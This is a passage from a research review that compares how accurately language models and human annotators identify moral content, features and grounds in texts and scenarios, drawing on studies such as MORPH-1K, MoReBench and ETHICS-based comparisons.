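People agreed with each other more than with any model on all three questions. GPT-4 came closest to human agreement on whether an event carries a moral judgment, the question on which people agreed least, and was furthest behind on the kind of judgment. The annotators had an advantage because they had discussed difficult cases over several rounds of training, while the models received only a prompt. Some of their agreement may come from conventions they worked out together. But a project that needs consistent labels depends on such conventions, so a model that doesn't follow them is less useful.

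Extra training data also helped Longformer, a much smaller model than GPT-4. On the full collection, a Longformer classifier trained on the human labels beat GPT-4 at finding events with a moral judgment (F1 of 0.64 against 0.60). The models date from 2023 or earlier, so we can't tell from these results whether a current model would still fall short.

Becker and colleagues used newer models on German passages. Two annotators with a background in linguistics independently decided whether each passage used a moral value to support a demand, and their kappa was 0.71. The best score by a single model in that study was a macro F1 of 0.77. To compare the two figures, we can use a simple relation that holds when both labellers say yes equally often:

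macro F1 = (1 + κ) / 2

By this formula, the two linguists' kappa of 0.71 corresponds to a macro F1 of about 0.86, so the best model seems to have agreed with the reference less closely than the linguists agreed with each other. The comparison is rough because the linguists' kappa comes from the first round of labelling, while the models were tested on a corrected set in which experts had found moralising that earlier annotators missed. The corrections may have made the models' task harder.

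The correction also showed that trained people can miss many cases of moralising. Two annotators had read every passage, and an expert had settled their disagreements. Three experts then rechecked the test passages marked as neutral and found 278 more cases. The procedure that Becker and colleagues describe used no model's labels, so this evidence is independent of the models.

### Short acts and everyday dilemmas

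Two studies from 2026 used texts closer to scenarios. In both, models labelled material for a larger experiment, and people then checked the labels.

In *Is LLM's Moral Decision Compositional?*, a model rated 229 acts on a scale from −2 for extreme wrongs to +2 for extreme virtues. Each act was described in a sentence or less, such as a person throwing their cat across the room for scratching the furniture. Three annotators rated the same acts without seeing the model's ratings. The model matched the median of their ratings on 207 acts (90.4%) and was within one level of it on all but one act. Two annotators gave the same rating 88.8% of the time. These percentages don't establish that the model was better than a person, because the median of three ratings is more reliable than one person's rating.

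The results are still good, but the acts were probably easier to rate than most material. Psychologists wrote many of them to represent a clear moral concern, and 80 added acts were meant to be extreme. The model matched the annotators on 187 of the 191 acts where all three agreed, but it matched their middle rating on only 20 of the 38 where they didn't. At least one of the model's labels looks wrong under its instructions, which say +2 is for exceptional and often self-sacrificial acts. A healthcare worker volunteers to treat highly contagious patients in a deadly epidemic, knowing the risk of infection, and the model rated this as a minor virtue.

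The 198 matches on moral foundations in the same study shouldn't count as a model's score, because the study attributes only the severity labels to a model. The foundation labels may have come from the published research that supplied most of the acts.

Li, Kang and De Bie (2026), in *Untangling Input Language from Reasoning Language*, used longer stories, consisting of 847 Reddit posts in which people describe a conflict and ask whether they behaved badly, and 1,048 dilemmas adapted from a Chinese dataset. Five models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek-R1, scored how strongly each story involved six moral concerns, on a scale from −2 to 2. The final label was the median of the five scores.

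Two people checked 40 cases, chosen to include many hard ones. The models' combined score was within one point of theirs on 78% to 93% of items. This is a lenient test on a five-point scale, because a labeller that always answered 0 would also be within one point unless the person chose one of the extremes. Kappas for purity ranged from −0.05 (no better than chance) to 0.62. Care was the easiest concern to label for both people and models, and purity was the hardest.

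The check used only two people and 40 cases, so it can reveal a serious problem but can't rank models against annotators. Li and colleagues acknowledge that it is small and advise caution about the results for purity.

The same study also compared verdicts, and the models were more lenient than people, although they reported more moral content. Reddit users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in 53.6% of the 847 posts, while the 13 models did so in 39.6% on average. Twelve of the 13, including Claude Sonnet 4, were more lenient than the Reddit users. On the Chinese dilemmas, the averages were 50.0% for people and 29.7% for models. Reddit users who comment on strangers' conflicts are not a representative group, so the models may not be too lenient by everyone's standards.

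### The expert check and the stolen cat

Some of the models' apparent false alarms could be correct if people often miss moral content. Skorski and Landowska conclude that people systematically miss moral content that models identify. The expert who reviewed posts for them agreed with the model's labels in most cases.

This conclusion is one-sided because the expert saw only posts where a model had reported much more than people did. A fair test would also include posts where people reported more, posts where both agreed, and posts that neither marked. It would use more than one expert, since experts disagree too, and would not tell them who gave which label.

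One published example is a comment about a stolen cat. The writer is angry that the owner has not reported the theft to the police after a week, and tells her to break off contact with her boyfriend. No human annotator marked any moral content. Claude Sonnet 4 marked three moral foundations: care, because of the concern for the cat; fairness, because theft is unjust; and authority, because the writer appeals to the police to restore order.

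The annotators seem to have missed something in this comment, which condemns a theft and blames the owner for failing to act. Care and fairness are reasonable labels. Authority is much more doubtful, because telling someone to call the police after a theft is ordinary practical advice, and the writer wants the owner to get her cat back and isn't expressing respect for hierarchy or tradition.

A broader definition of authority could justify the label, such as that of Lei and colleagues, which includes the idea that authorities should maintain social order. The prompt for Claude gave no definition, so it left open which reading was correct. In another published example, Claude marked authority because a comment suggested removing a dictator. Since the category covers both respect for authority and subversion of it, a model could justify marking it for almost any text that mentions the police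 or a government. An expert who agrees that the cat comment has moral content may still disagree with one or more of the three labels.

The expert's opinion is also in tension with the error rates in the same study. Suppose that authority appears in 10% of Reddit comments, and that three average annotators have all left a comment unmarked. By the estimated error rates, an authority label from Claude on that comment would have about a 10% chance of being correct. If authority appeared in 30% of comments, the chance would be 31%. At either rate, most labels that only the model gives should be false alarms, but the expert sided with the model in most cases.

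The calculation assumes that annotators make mistakes independently. If they tend to overlook the same comments, three missing marks are weaker evidence against the model's label. The model would then be right more often, and the study would overstate the models' false positive rates. But the expert may also have been generous, or the posts with the most extra labels may have been unusually clear cases. A check on a random sample could distinguish these explanations.

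### Do models label moral content more accurately than people?

The case for using models in place of annotators on scenarios goes further than the results themselves. It runs roughly as follows:

1. The reference labels are right, or close enough to right.
2. The annotators in the comparison are the ones who would otherwise do the work.
3. The measure weighs misses and false alarms as the research requires.
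4. Results on posts and news carry over to scenarios.
5. Therefore, a model will label the moral content of scenarios more accurately than people would.

People's 52.7% false negative rate is an estimate, because nobody has an independent record of which texts truly express each moral foundation. Suppose a model marks authority whenever a comment mentions the police, and a few annotators do the same. The calculation could treat these marks as correct and count everyone else's unmarked comments as misses, even if those people were right. The model would then appear more accurate than it is, and most people would appear less accurate than they are.

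People also miss moral content in studies where no model helped to set the reference labels. The 278 additional cases in the German test set are a good example, and the stolen cat comment is a plausible one. Annotators therefore probably miss a substantial amount of moral content. It is much less certain that they miss half of it, or that all the extra content a model finds is really there.

The models look best when compared with online workers, whose balanced accuracy on the news passages averaged 62% to 64%. The trained annotators of the Reddit comments averaged 69% to 76% on the individual moral foundations. GPT-4 was about level with the best annotators on everyday comments, but on news events it agreed with the trained students less than they agreed with each other. Researchers who can recruit and train careful annotators have less reason to expect a model to do better.

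The case for using a model is fairly strong when a project would otherwise rely on one average annotator. Most projects can't choose the best annotators in advance, and newer models have sometimes beaten trained annotators. Claude Sonnet 4 ranked above all six Reddit annotators on care, authority and sanctity.

Projects usually collect several labels for each text, which changes the comparison between models and people. If three average Reddit annotators made independent mistakes, and one mark were enough to count a moral foundation as present, together they would miss about 12% of cases and wrongly report the foundation in about 16% of the other comments. On average, the models missed 15.5% and wrongly reported 17.1% on Reddit. In practice the three people would probably miss more, because annotators tend to overlook the same texts. Still, much of the models' apparent sensitivity could come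 from marking foundations as present more often, which a team can also do by changing how it combines its labels.

Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on how rare a feature is, so a labeller can score higher on it while making more mistakes in total. Ren and colleagues report that annotators marked care in 20% of their labels for tweets. Correcting for the estimated error rates gives a true share of about 31%. In 1,000 such tweets, Claude Sonnet 4 would make about 269 mistakes about care and the average annotator about 204, although Claude has the higher balanced accuracy. Claude would make fewer mistakes only if more than about 40% of the tweets expressed care.

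For some purposes, though, misses matter more than false alarms. Claude would mark about 288 of the 310 tweets that express care, while the average annotator would find about 154. A person checking every tweet Claude marked would also have to reject about 247 false alarms. That could be worth the effort for a researcher collecting examples of rare wrongs, but so many false alarms would not be acceptable to one who uses the labels unchecked to estimate how often characters in a game cause harm. Anyone claiming that models are more accurate should therefore specify the use.

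These results may not carry over from posts to scenarios. In most of the comparisons, people and models labelled whether a writer expressed a moral concern, but a story may contain no moral language to help them. Annotators who skim tweets may also read stories more attentively, which could narrow the gap between people and models in how much moral content they miss.

The severity ratings of short acts are some evidence that models can judge acts described without moral language. A sentence about a thrown cat contains no praise or blame, and the model still rated such acts much as people did. But each sentence described a single act and little else. On the 500 short items tested by Machidon and colleagues, three leading models agreed with the human majority about as often as a person would, or slightly less often. Neither result shows that models find more than people do in a longer scene.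 To show that, researchers would need several annotators and a model to answer the same questions about the same full scenes, and a reference that doesn't depend on the annotators or the model alone.

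## Finding the morally relevant features among irrelevant details

Most texts in the comparisons so far were short, and nearly everything in them had some bearing on the label. A scene in a novel or a game also describes the weather, the furniture and people's clothes, and a lie may take up two words in the middle. Here is an invented, less tidy version of the story about the nurse who lied about a forgotten call:

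> Ward 6 had new blue curtains. On Tuesday evening a nurse told a man with a broken wrist that she would ring his daughter after supper. Supper came late because the lift was out of order. At nine the nurse went home without ringing anyone. It rained all night. In the morning the man asked whether his daughter had picked up. "She did," said the nurse, and she opened the curtains.

The moral content is much the same, but the word "promises" no longer appears. To find the lie, a labeller has to connect what the nurse said on Tuesday evening with what she did at nine and what she said the next morning, and ignore the curtains, the lift and the rain. In the original version, the author had already picked out the relevant facts and connected them.

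### How a tidy vignette makes labelling easier

*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025) uses the term "pre-highlighting" for the ways a vignette signals which details are morally relevant. Vignette writers keep the details whose moral importance is obvious and cut the eye-catching ones that don't matter. They use verbs such as "steal" and "save", which tell the reader what is at stake, and they usually end with a dilemma and a question asking for a judgment. Readers also expect a storyteller to mention only what matters, so they assume that every detail in the text is relevant.

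In one published vignette, a technology reviewer receives a product that she finds poor and potentially harmful to users. The question is whether she should criticise it publicly or stay silent to protect her relationship with the company. A labeller could find the main morally relevant features, the harm and the relationship, by copying them straight from the text.

In *Beyond Verdicts*, Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar surveyed 69 papers from 2020 to 2025 that tested the moral competence of language models. They judged that only the Jiminy Cricket study of text adventures gave a model raw information from which it had to extract the morally relevant details. They compared the usual method to doing 99% of the work for the model and then testing it on the last 1%. The figure is rhetorical, but the concern applies to anyone who tests a model on vignettes and then uses it to label game scenes.

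Tidy vignettes do not test moral sensitivity. In a labelling task that does, the labeller receives a scenario without a list of categories and writes down every fact that should affect what someone ought to do. For the nurse, a good answer would mention that she said she would ring the patient's daughter, that she did not, and that she told the patient that she had. It might add that he now wrongly believes his daughter has heard from the hospital.

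Open-ended lists of morally relevant features are harder to score than answers to fixed questions. Percentage agreement and Cohen's kappa both require a count of the cases that neither labeller marked, but the facts that both labellers rightly left out can't be counted. Scorers also have to decide whether "dishonesty towards a patient" and "she said something false" are the same feature. Researchers have tried asking people which of two lists is better, checking lists against criteria written by experts, and comparing a model's list with the one it gives for a version of the story with fewer irrelevant details.

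### Comparing lists from models and people

For their first experiment, Kilov and colleagues took 12 vignettes from published research. Six models and 22 members of the public answered the same questions about them. They named up to five morally relevant features, divided 100 points among them by importance and gave a reason for each. They also recommended an action and said what further information might matter. Another 590 people each compared five pairs of answers and chose, among other things, which answer in each pair had better identified the morally salient features.

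The group analysed these choices with the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each system a coefficient β. The probability that system A beats system B depends on the difference between their coefficients:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(β_A − β_B))

The human answers have a coefficient of 0, so GPT-4o's 0.33 is a modest lead, meaning it would win about 58% of comparisons with them.

The second experiment used stories the models were unlikely to have seen in training. The group chose 30 narratives from an unpublished collection of 351 and had GPT-4o rewrite them to remove morally loaded language and place the morally relevant features among irrelevant details. A moral philosopher picked the best 12. In one of them, a volunteer for a cat rescue visits a home where three thin children in worn clothes try to hug him. He reports that the home is unsuitable for a cat, and his boss tells him not to tell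 anyone else what he saw. The story also includes recent rain, a passing train and the volunteer's build, and it never uses a word like "neglect".

This time the group also recruited 12 professional philosophers to answer, and 586 new assessors compared the answers. The table gives the coefficients for identifying features and the share of comparisons each model would win against the human answers. "No clear difference" means the difference from people was not statistically significant.

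| System | Published vignettes | New vignettes with irrelevant details |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No clear difference |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No clear difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No clear difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Philosophers | Not included | No clear difference |

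In the second experiment, Claude and Gemini also did worse than people at weighing the features. No system differed significantly from people in giving reasons or reaching a conclusion. Kilov and colleagues conclude that ordinary vignettes may make models look more competent than they are, because they leave out a step that several models fail.

However, the human answers in both experiments were better than average. In the first experiment, four to six members of the public answered each vignette, and the researchers chose the best answer, but they used each model's first answer. This makes the models' lead in the first experiment more impressive and their deficit in the second less serious. If a model and five people gave equally good answers on average, and everyone could always tell which answer was best, the model would beat the chosen human answer only one time in six. Claude won about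 41% of the time, so the result doesn't show that it was worse than an average person.

The assessors judged which answer they preferred, and nobody had established which features were correct. On average, about 73% of assessors agreed with the majority about which answer was better, compared with the 61% to 64% expected if groups of eight to twelve people chose at random. The researchers acknowledge that assessors may also have responded to style. The philosophers' results suggest either that moral philosophers are no better than the public at spotting what matters in these stories, or that the assessors did not reward what philosophers do better.

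The smaller differences are probably less certain than the published p-values suggest. If each assessor made five comparisons, the standard error of each coefficient would be about 0.09 in the first experiment and 0.10 in the second. The p-values imply standard errors of about 0.065 and 0.07, which would fit roughly twice as many comparisons as the paper describes. With the larger errors, only GPT-4o and o1 would be significantly ahead in the first experiment, and only Claude and Gemini would be significantly behind in the second. Claude's change from a small lead to a clear deficit would still be hard to explain by chance variation among the assessors.

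It is less clear that irrelevant details caused the change. The second set of stories was also new, contained less moral language and came with different human answers. Any of these could have changed the coefficients, and a better set of human answers would lower every model's score even if the models performed as well as before. To isolate the effect of the details, researchers would have to give each labeller the same story with and without them.

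### Checking a list against experts' criteria

*MoReBench* (2025) pairs 1,000 moral dilemmas with 23,018 criteria for a good answer, written in advance by specialists in moral philosophy. About 39% of the criteria concern identifying moral considerations, and the rest concern reasoning and advice. A language model checks whether an answer meets each criterion. Two experts who did the same check by hand usually agreed, with a kappa of 0.75.

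Models at the time met many of the criteria but missed a good share. Zhu and Lazar (2026) argue in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?* that this was partly because the models had written open-ended analyses while the philosophers had written checklists. They asked models to write checklists for 100 of the dilemmas. The checklists from Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6 captured 84% to 89% of the human criteria, weighted by importance, compared with 68% to 72% for the same models' open-ended answers.

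This supports their view that a model may notice something and still leave it out of an essay. Researchers who need a complete set of features should ask for a list. But the smaller models' scores make the checklist results harder to interpret. Llama 3.1 8B captured 86%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and even a 3-billion-parameter Llama captured 81%. Either small models are very good at this task, or the check accepts fairly general items. The check also doesn't penalise long lists for including irrelevant items. And since the dilemmas were written to present moral conflicts, a high score is weak evidence that a model can find a lie in a page of description.

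### Emotional distractor texts

In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when an unrelated story comes before a moral question. They chose 10 positive, 10 neutral and 10 negative short narratives, based on people's ratings of how pleasant or unpleasant each one was. One positive narrative describes a leisurely breakfast, and one negative narrative describes an encounter with a drunk man who smells of urine. They removed narratives that had a moral lesson or described extreme events, such as a death in the family, which might excuse someone from their usual duties. They rewrote the rest in the second person and joined each to a scenario with the word "Later".

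In one test, the models had to choose between two actions. The table covers the low-ambiguity scenarios, such as whether to help the victim of a hit-and-run, and gives the average probability that the model chose the action that followed a moral rule over the one that broke it.

| Model | No added text | Positive | Neutral | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 99.6% | 98.8% |
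| Gemma 3 (4B) | 97.6% | 98.1% | 97.9% | 95.8% |
| Qwen3 (4B) | 98.0% | 99.1% | 98.8% | 86.1% |
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 96.2% | 74.7% | 75.7% | 66.5% |

Llama 3.2's score dropped by about 30 points, but a neutral story alone lowered it by about 20, apparently because any extra text disrupted this small model. Qwen3 shows a clearer emotional effect, since only the negative stories lowered its score. GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, lost about one point.

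The distractor texts also affected verdicts about other people. On 500 everyday actions, negative stories raised the average probability that Qwen3 called an action wrong from 12% to 33%. These scenarios averaged only 57 characters, compared with 941 for the distractors, so most of the input was about the unrelated event. But a neutral story also changed verdicts on Reddit posts averaging 2,158 characters, cutting the probability that Qwen3 blamed the poster alone from 49% to 22%.

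Telling the models to ignore irrelevant context did not reliably reduce its effect on their answers and sometimes increased it. Letting them reason before answering reduced the effect. In one reasoning trace, though, Qwen3 wrote that an unpleasant experience with a messy roommate might have put the user in a bad mood and influenced the decision. That is plausible as a prediction of what a person would do, but it is a poor reason for a moral choice. The example also shows how hard it is to find text that is irrelevant to every reading of a question. Shaw and colleagues say they can't guarantee irrelevance for all purposes.

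These experiments measured choices and verdicts, so they don't reveal whether the models overlooked a morally relevant feature or noticed it and answered differently anyway.

### MORPH-1K

In 2026 a team that overlaps with the one behind the 2025 experiments released MORPH-1K, a benchmark that compares a model's feature lists for the same story with and without distractions. Kilov and colleagues wanted a method that needs neither human answers nor a second model as a judge, since the judge would need the very ability under test. It works as follows:

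1. GPT-5.4 writes short moral vignettes about everyday situations. Each combines one or two themes from Moral Foundations Theory with a personal, professional or institutional setting, or one involving outsiders. The team keeps 1,000 of 4,532 vignettes, spread evenly over the combinations.
2. Each vignette gets several distracting versions. One of Shaw's positive, neutral or negative stories comes before it, or an unrelated chat history does, or GPT-5.4 adds irrelevant details to the vignette itself.
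3. A model lists every morally relevant feature it can find, three times for each version. The team merges the three lists and removes duplicates.
4. An embedding model converts the features into lists of 4,096 numbers, so that texts with similar meanings should get similar numbers. Cosine similarity then compares two features on a scale from −1 to 1.
5. Each feature in one list receives the score of its closest match in the other list, and the average of these scores is the similarity of the two lists.

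For a clean list *A* and a distracted list *B*, the last step can be written as:

S(A → B) = (1 / |A|) × Σ_{a in A} max_{b in B} cos(a, b)

The team calculates both S(A → B) and S(B → A). S(A → B) should fall if the distractions cause a model to drop a feature, and S(B → A) should fall if they cause it to add an unrelated one.

Even unrelated moral texts resemble each other, so the average similarity needs a baseline. For each model, the team took 500 pairs of vignettes that differed in setting and moral theme, compared the model's answers within each pair, and used the average similarity as the baseline.

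| Model | Floor | Average similarity, clean and distracted |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.60 | 0.855 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 0.853 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.61 | 0.853 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | 0.69 | 0.850 |
| Gemma 4 (31B) | 0.57 | 0.849 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.58 | 0.834 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.64 | 0.824 |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 0.63 | 0.803 |

Every model stayed well above its floor under all five distractions (three kinds of emotional story, irrelevant details and chat histories). But the distractions changed how many features the models listed, and the change was statistically significant in 34 of 40 combinations of model and distraction. The paper doesn't report the size or direction of these changes, and with 1,000 vignettes even a small change can be significant. Kilov and colleagues conclude that the distractions mostly changed how finely the models divided up the moral content, while the content itself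 stayed the same.

### Does a stable list show moral sensitivity?

Stable lists alone don't show moral sensitivity. A model that misses the nurse's lie in both versions of the story has a stable list but is wrong both times. Kilov and colleagues agree that stability is necessary but not sufficient for moral sensitivity, and they recommend occasional checks of the lists' quality. They also rely on earlier research in which models did well on clean vignettes. That research is reasonable support, but much of it comes from other models and other stories, so it can't establish that these eight models found the right features in these 1,000 vignettes.

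They also worry that a model could score well by giving the same generic answer every time. The floor guards against this better than they acknowledge. A model that listed "honesty, harm, fairness" for every story would also give identical answers to unrelated vignettes, so its score would not exceed its floor. The floor doesn't guard against a list that fits a story's general topic but misses the detail that decides the case.

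A threshold of 0.61 is very low for detecting missing features. Suppose a clean list has ten features. A feature that survives the distraction scores 0.87, and one that disappears still scores 0.65 because something else in the list resembles it. If one feature disappears, the average barely drops, from 0.87 to 0.85, even if that feature is a lie told in the scenario. If five disappear, the average is 0.76, still far above the threshold.

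Kilov's team tested whether the measure could detect failure by running a much weaker model, Qwen2.5 0.5B. Several of its scores fell to the floor or below. This is good evidence that the measure detects when a model's answers have little to do with the story, but it doesn't establish that the measure detects the loss of one or two features. Comparing two separate runs on the same clean vignette would test that better. If those also scored about 0.85, the distractions would have had almost no effect, but if they scored 0.95, the distractions would have caused the models to lose or add features.

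Opposite claims can also have similar embeddings. "The nurse told the patient the truth" and "the nurse did not tell the patient the truth" share almost every word. Zhu and Lazar, one of whom also co-wrote the MORPH-1K paper, say that embedding models are not sensitive to normative elements, and that two considerations with a similarity above 0.70 may still differ in meaning. They therefore had a language model read the lists as well, which reintroduces the unproven judge that MORPH-1K was meant to avoid. Kilov and colleagues concede that changes in the number of features could reflect moral changes that their measure is too coarse to detect.

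Another weakness is that GPT-5.4 wrote the vignettes, using themes from Claude Opus 4.6, and both models were among the eight tested. Neither clearly outscored the rest, so there is no sign that a model benefits from labelling its own stories. But all eight may recognise moral content more easily in stories written by a language model than in stories written by people. The team also screened the vignettes with a moral dictionary and prioritised those with the strongest moral wording, which makes the intended theme easy to verify but also makes the labelling easier.

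The added details may not always be irrelevant. Two experts checked 30 altered vignettes and almost always agreed that the additions made no moral difference. But in the paper's example, a family is arguing over who should care for its ageing relatives, and one of the added details is that the woman who wants to hire an agency works as a nurse. Some readers would think that her training gives her a stronger reason to help, or that she already does enough caring at work. For them, a labeller should respond to this detail by adding to its list of morally relevant features rather than leaving the list unchanged.

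### Whether the results conflict

As the MORPH-1K team says, its findings are more optimistic than those of the 2025 experiments and Shaw's study, but the three sets of results are compatible. The 2025 experiments tested whether people preferred a model's features to those in a selected human answer. MORPH-1K tested whether a model's features stayed similar when irrelevant text was added. A model that named the same weaker features every time could do worse than people on the first test and still pass the second.

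The stories also differ. Those in the 2025 paper avoid loaded language and hide the relevant facts among other details. MORPH-1K adds distractions but keeps the original wording, and its example about the ageing relatives ends by stating the dilemma in terms of obligation and loyalty. It therefore tests whether a model can ignore distractions when the text already identifies the moral issue. Labelling game scenes is closer to finding moral content that the text does not identify.

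Shaw's distractors were also harder to ignore in their original form. When Shaw's models had to choose between two actions, the unpleasant event and the later moral choice happened to the same person. In MORPH-1K, the question about "the following story" comes between the distractor and the story, so the prompt identifies which part to label. The models tested on MORPH-1K were also larger and reasoned at length before answering. Shaw's group had already found that a large model's answers barely changed and that reasoning helped a small one, so stable results from eight recent reasoning models are about what one would expect.

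A researcher can be fairly confident that unrelated text won't make a current model miss an openly described moral problem. There is much less evidence on whether a model would notice a lie mentioned in flat language halfway down a page. Neither the 2025 experiments, which had no clean versions of the stories, nor MORPH-1K, which didn't include people, could compare how clutter affects people and models. A direct test would give annotators and models the same scenes in clean and cluttered versions and ask a fixed question, such as whether anyone deceives anyone. Researchers could then count how many lies each labeller finds in the clean version but misses in the cluttered one, without having to measure how similar two lists are.

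## The same verdict on different moral grounds

A model can label a nurse's act wrong without detecting that she lied about a forgotten call. It might apply the label because she forgot, because she neglected a patient, or because the hospital stories in its training data often describe poor care. An annotator using Machidon and colleagues' list of ten principles can select 1,023 different combinations of grounds for judging an act wrong, so agreement on the verdict is weak evidence of agreement on the grounds.

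Verdicts may be enough for a researcher who wants to predict how many readers would condemn an act. But a researcher who is counting lies or broken promises needs the model to identify the moral grounds correctly, and a high score on verdicts doesn't show that it can.

Changing a single feature of a scenario can show what a verdict depends on. If the nurse admits in the morning that she forgot, a labeller who condemned the lie should change the verdict, but one who condemned the forgetting should not. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) shows how models can fail such a test. Models matched people's ratings on 30 moral scenarios. But people thought it much less moral to campaign for the release of rightfully convicted prisoners than of wrongfully convicted ones, while the models rated the two campaigns about the same. The four models included GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o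 mini, so the result is better evidence that a match with people's ratings can be misleading than of how current models behave.

### Verdicts on 500 items

Machidon and colleagues made the most direct comparison of verdicts and grounds. Three annotators from a pool of five judged each of 500 items from the ETHICS dataset. Seven models judged the same items. Three were frontier models and four were smaller open models, including two from GaMS, a family adapted for Slovene. The table shows how often each model matched the majority verdict.

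| Model | Overall | Commonsense | Deontology | Justice | Utilitarianism | Virtue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 88.9% | 91.0% | 93.9% | 82.0% | 91.9% | 86.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.7% | 94.0% | 88.8% | 88.0% | 87.9% | 85.0% |
| ChatGPT 5.2 | 88.3% | 93.0% | 87.8% | 85.0% | 91.9% | 84.0% |
| Gemma 27B | 85.9% | 92.0% | 88.8% | 73.0% | 87.9% | 88.0% |
| GaMS 27B | 80.0% | 88.0% | 73.5% | 73.0% | 78.8% | 86.9% |
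| GaMS 12B | 79.9% | 80.0% | 80.6% | 76.0% | 77.8% | 85.0% |
| Gemma 12B | 78.5% | 91.0% | 81.6% | 81.0% | 50.5% | 88.0% |

The frontier models did well in every part. Gemma 12B performed at about chance level on utilitarianism, despite scoring 78.5% overall.

The comparison of grounds covers only three of the five parts. In commonsense morality, the grounds were the ten principles. In deontology, people and models marked the duty as impossible to fulfil, or the excuse as irrelevant, morally right or morally wrong. They could add principles if they treated the case as a moral one. In justice, they chose a single reason, such as "deserved" or "not deserved". For utilitarianism and virtue, they wrote short explanations, which the group has not yet analysed.

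### How much the grounds overlap

The next table gives the average Jaccard overlap between two sets of chosen principles. For questions with a single answer, it gives the share of pairs that chose the same answer.

| Ground | Two people | A person and a model | Two frontier models | Two open models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense | 0.420 | 0.350 | 0.687 | 0.566 |
| Principles, deontology | 0.265 | 0.235 | 0.478 | 0.297 |
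| Status of the excuse, deontology | 0.632 | 0.537 | 0.767 | 0.522 |
| Reason, justice | 0.727 | 0.648 | 0.760 | 0.573 |

People and models agreed much less on the moral grounds for a verdict than on the verdict itself. Two human annotators gave the same verdict 88.1% of the time, but they also agreed much less on the grounds. Most of the differences between a model and a person are therefore of a kind that also occurs between people.

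Only the gap between the first two columns is specific to models. The two columns are comparable because both pair individual labellers. On deontology principles the gap is only 0.03, which could easily be chance with at most 100 items and overlaps that can range from 0 to 1 on each. The gaps of 0.07 on commonsense principles and of eight to ten percentage points on the status of excuses and the reasons in justice are more substantial. None of these gaps suggests that models and people rely on radically different moral grounds.

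The overlap figures for a person and a model, 0.35 and 0.235, pool all the models, including the small open ones, so they don't show whether the frontier models came closer to people. They also combine items on which the verdicts matched with items on which they differed, so some of the divergence in grounds may come from disagreement about the verdict.

The frontier models agreed with one another more than people did on all four measures, with the largest difference on principles. The open models agreed more than people did on principles, but less on the other two questions. A researcher therefore learns less when three frontier models give the same moral ground than when three people do.

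*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found a similar pattern when models and people scored legal reasoning about cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Three model judges agreed more with each other about how comprehensive the reasoning was (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.41) than three people did (0.09). The models' scores correlated only weakly with the people's average (0.16 to 0.33). But the people agreed so little that their average was mostly noise, and no judge could correlate strongly with it. The study is therefore good evidence that models share habits of judgment, but it does little to show that those habits are wrong.

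### The toll booth and the stolen car

In one deontology item, a driver is asked whether he is supposed to pay cash at the toll booth. He answers, "No because I stole this car." All three annotators and every model rejected the excuse. Two of the annotators classified it as irrelevant, while all the models classified it as morally wrong.

The annotators' answer fits the question better. A driver owes the toll no matter who owns the car, so the theft doesn't affect whether he must pay. The models' answer reflects the theft, which is the most striking moral fact in the text but not what is wrong with the excuse.

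But the theft is both "morally wrong" and "irrelevant" to the toll, and the form allowed only one status. If the task had been to list the moral features of the scene, the models' answer would have been more useful, because it records the theft and "irrelevant" does not. It would suit a researcher labelling crimes in a driving game, but one studying how people make excuses would need to know that the theft has no bearing on the toll.

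The models' answers to another item are harder to defend. Someone who is supposed to walk the dog soon refuses because he walked it yesterday. All the human annotators labeled this excuse irrelevant. Several models labeled it morally wrong, although it is only a weak reason for not going out. One of the GaMS models accepted the excuse.

### The grounds that models prefer

These items are typical of a wider difference. The table shows each group's most common answer in each field and its share of the group's answers.

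| Field | Annotators | Frontier models | Open models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles, commonsense | Harm, 41.3% | Harm, 34.7% | Harm, 37.7% |
| Status of the excuse, deontology | Irrelevant, 37.9% | Morally wrong, 57.0% | Morally wrong, 55.8% |
| Reason, justice | Deserved, 52.0% | Not deserved, 46.0% | Deserved, 49.5% |

In justice, the frontier models chose "deserved" almost as often as "not deserved", at 44.0%, while the annotators chose "not deserved" 37.3% of the time. In one item, a seller thinks he deserves a customer's recommendation because he sold the customer a nice truck. The annotators found this reasonable, but the frontier models and both Gemma models did not. Machidon and colleagues suggest that people accept an informal expectation of a favour in return, whereas many models apply a standard closer to formal entitlement. The open models chose "other" for 13.8% of their reasons,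 possibly because they had trouble fitting cases into the categories.

On commonsense items, disrespect made up 25.7% of the principles that frontier models ticked and 18.4% of those that people ticked. People ticked promise-keeping and truthfulness more often than the models did. In the nurse's case, a model with this tendency would record a broken promise and a lie as a failure to respect the patient. That description is true, but it omits the two facts that a study of deception or promise-breaking would need.

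Promise-keeping was also the annotators' most frequent principle on deontology items, at 26.9%, and the models chose it much less often. This difference is hard to interpret because people and models probably weren't giving principles for the same items. Suppose there are 100 excuses, and each labeller picks one principle for every excuse they treat as moral. If people treat 40 as moral and pick promise-keeping for 15 of them, promise-keeping has a 37.5% share. If a model treats 80 as moral, picks promise-keeping for the same 15 and picks harm or disrespect for the rest, the share is only 19%, even though the model found every broken promise that people found.

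The commonsense results are less open to this problem, since people and models mostly agreed on which acts were wrong. They still depend on how many principles each labeller ticks. If a model ticks harm as often as people do but also ticks disrespect on many of the same items, harm makes up a smaller share of its ticks. To find out whether models miss broken promises, researchers would have to count how often each model ticked promise-keeping on the items where most annotators did.

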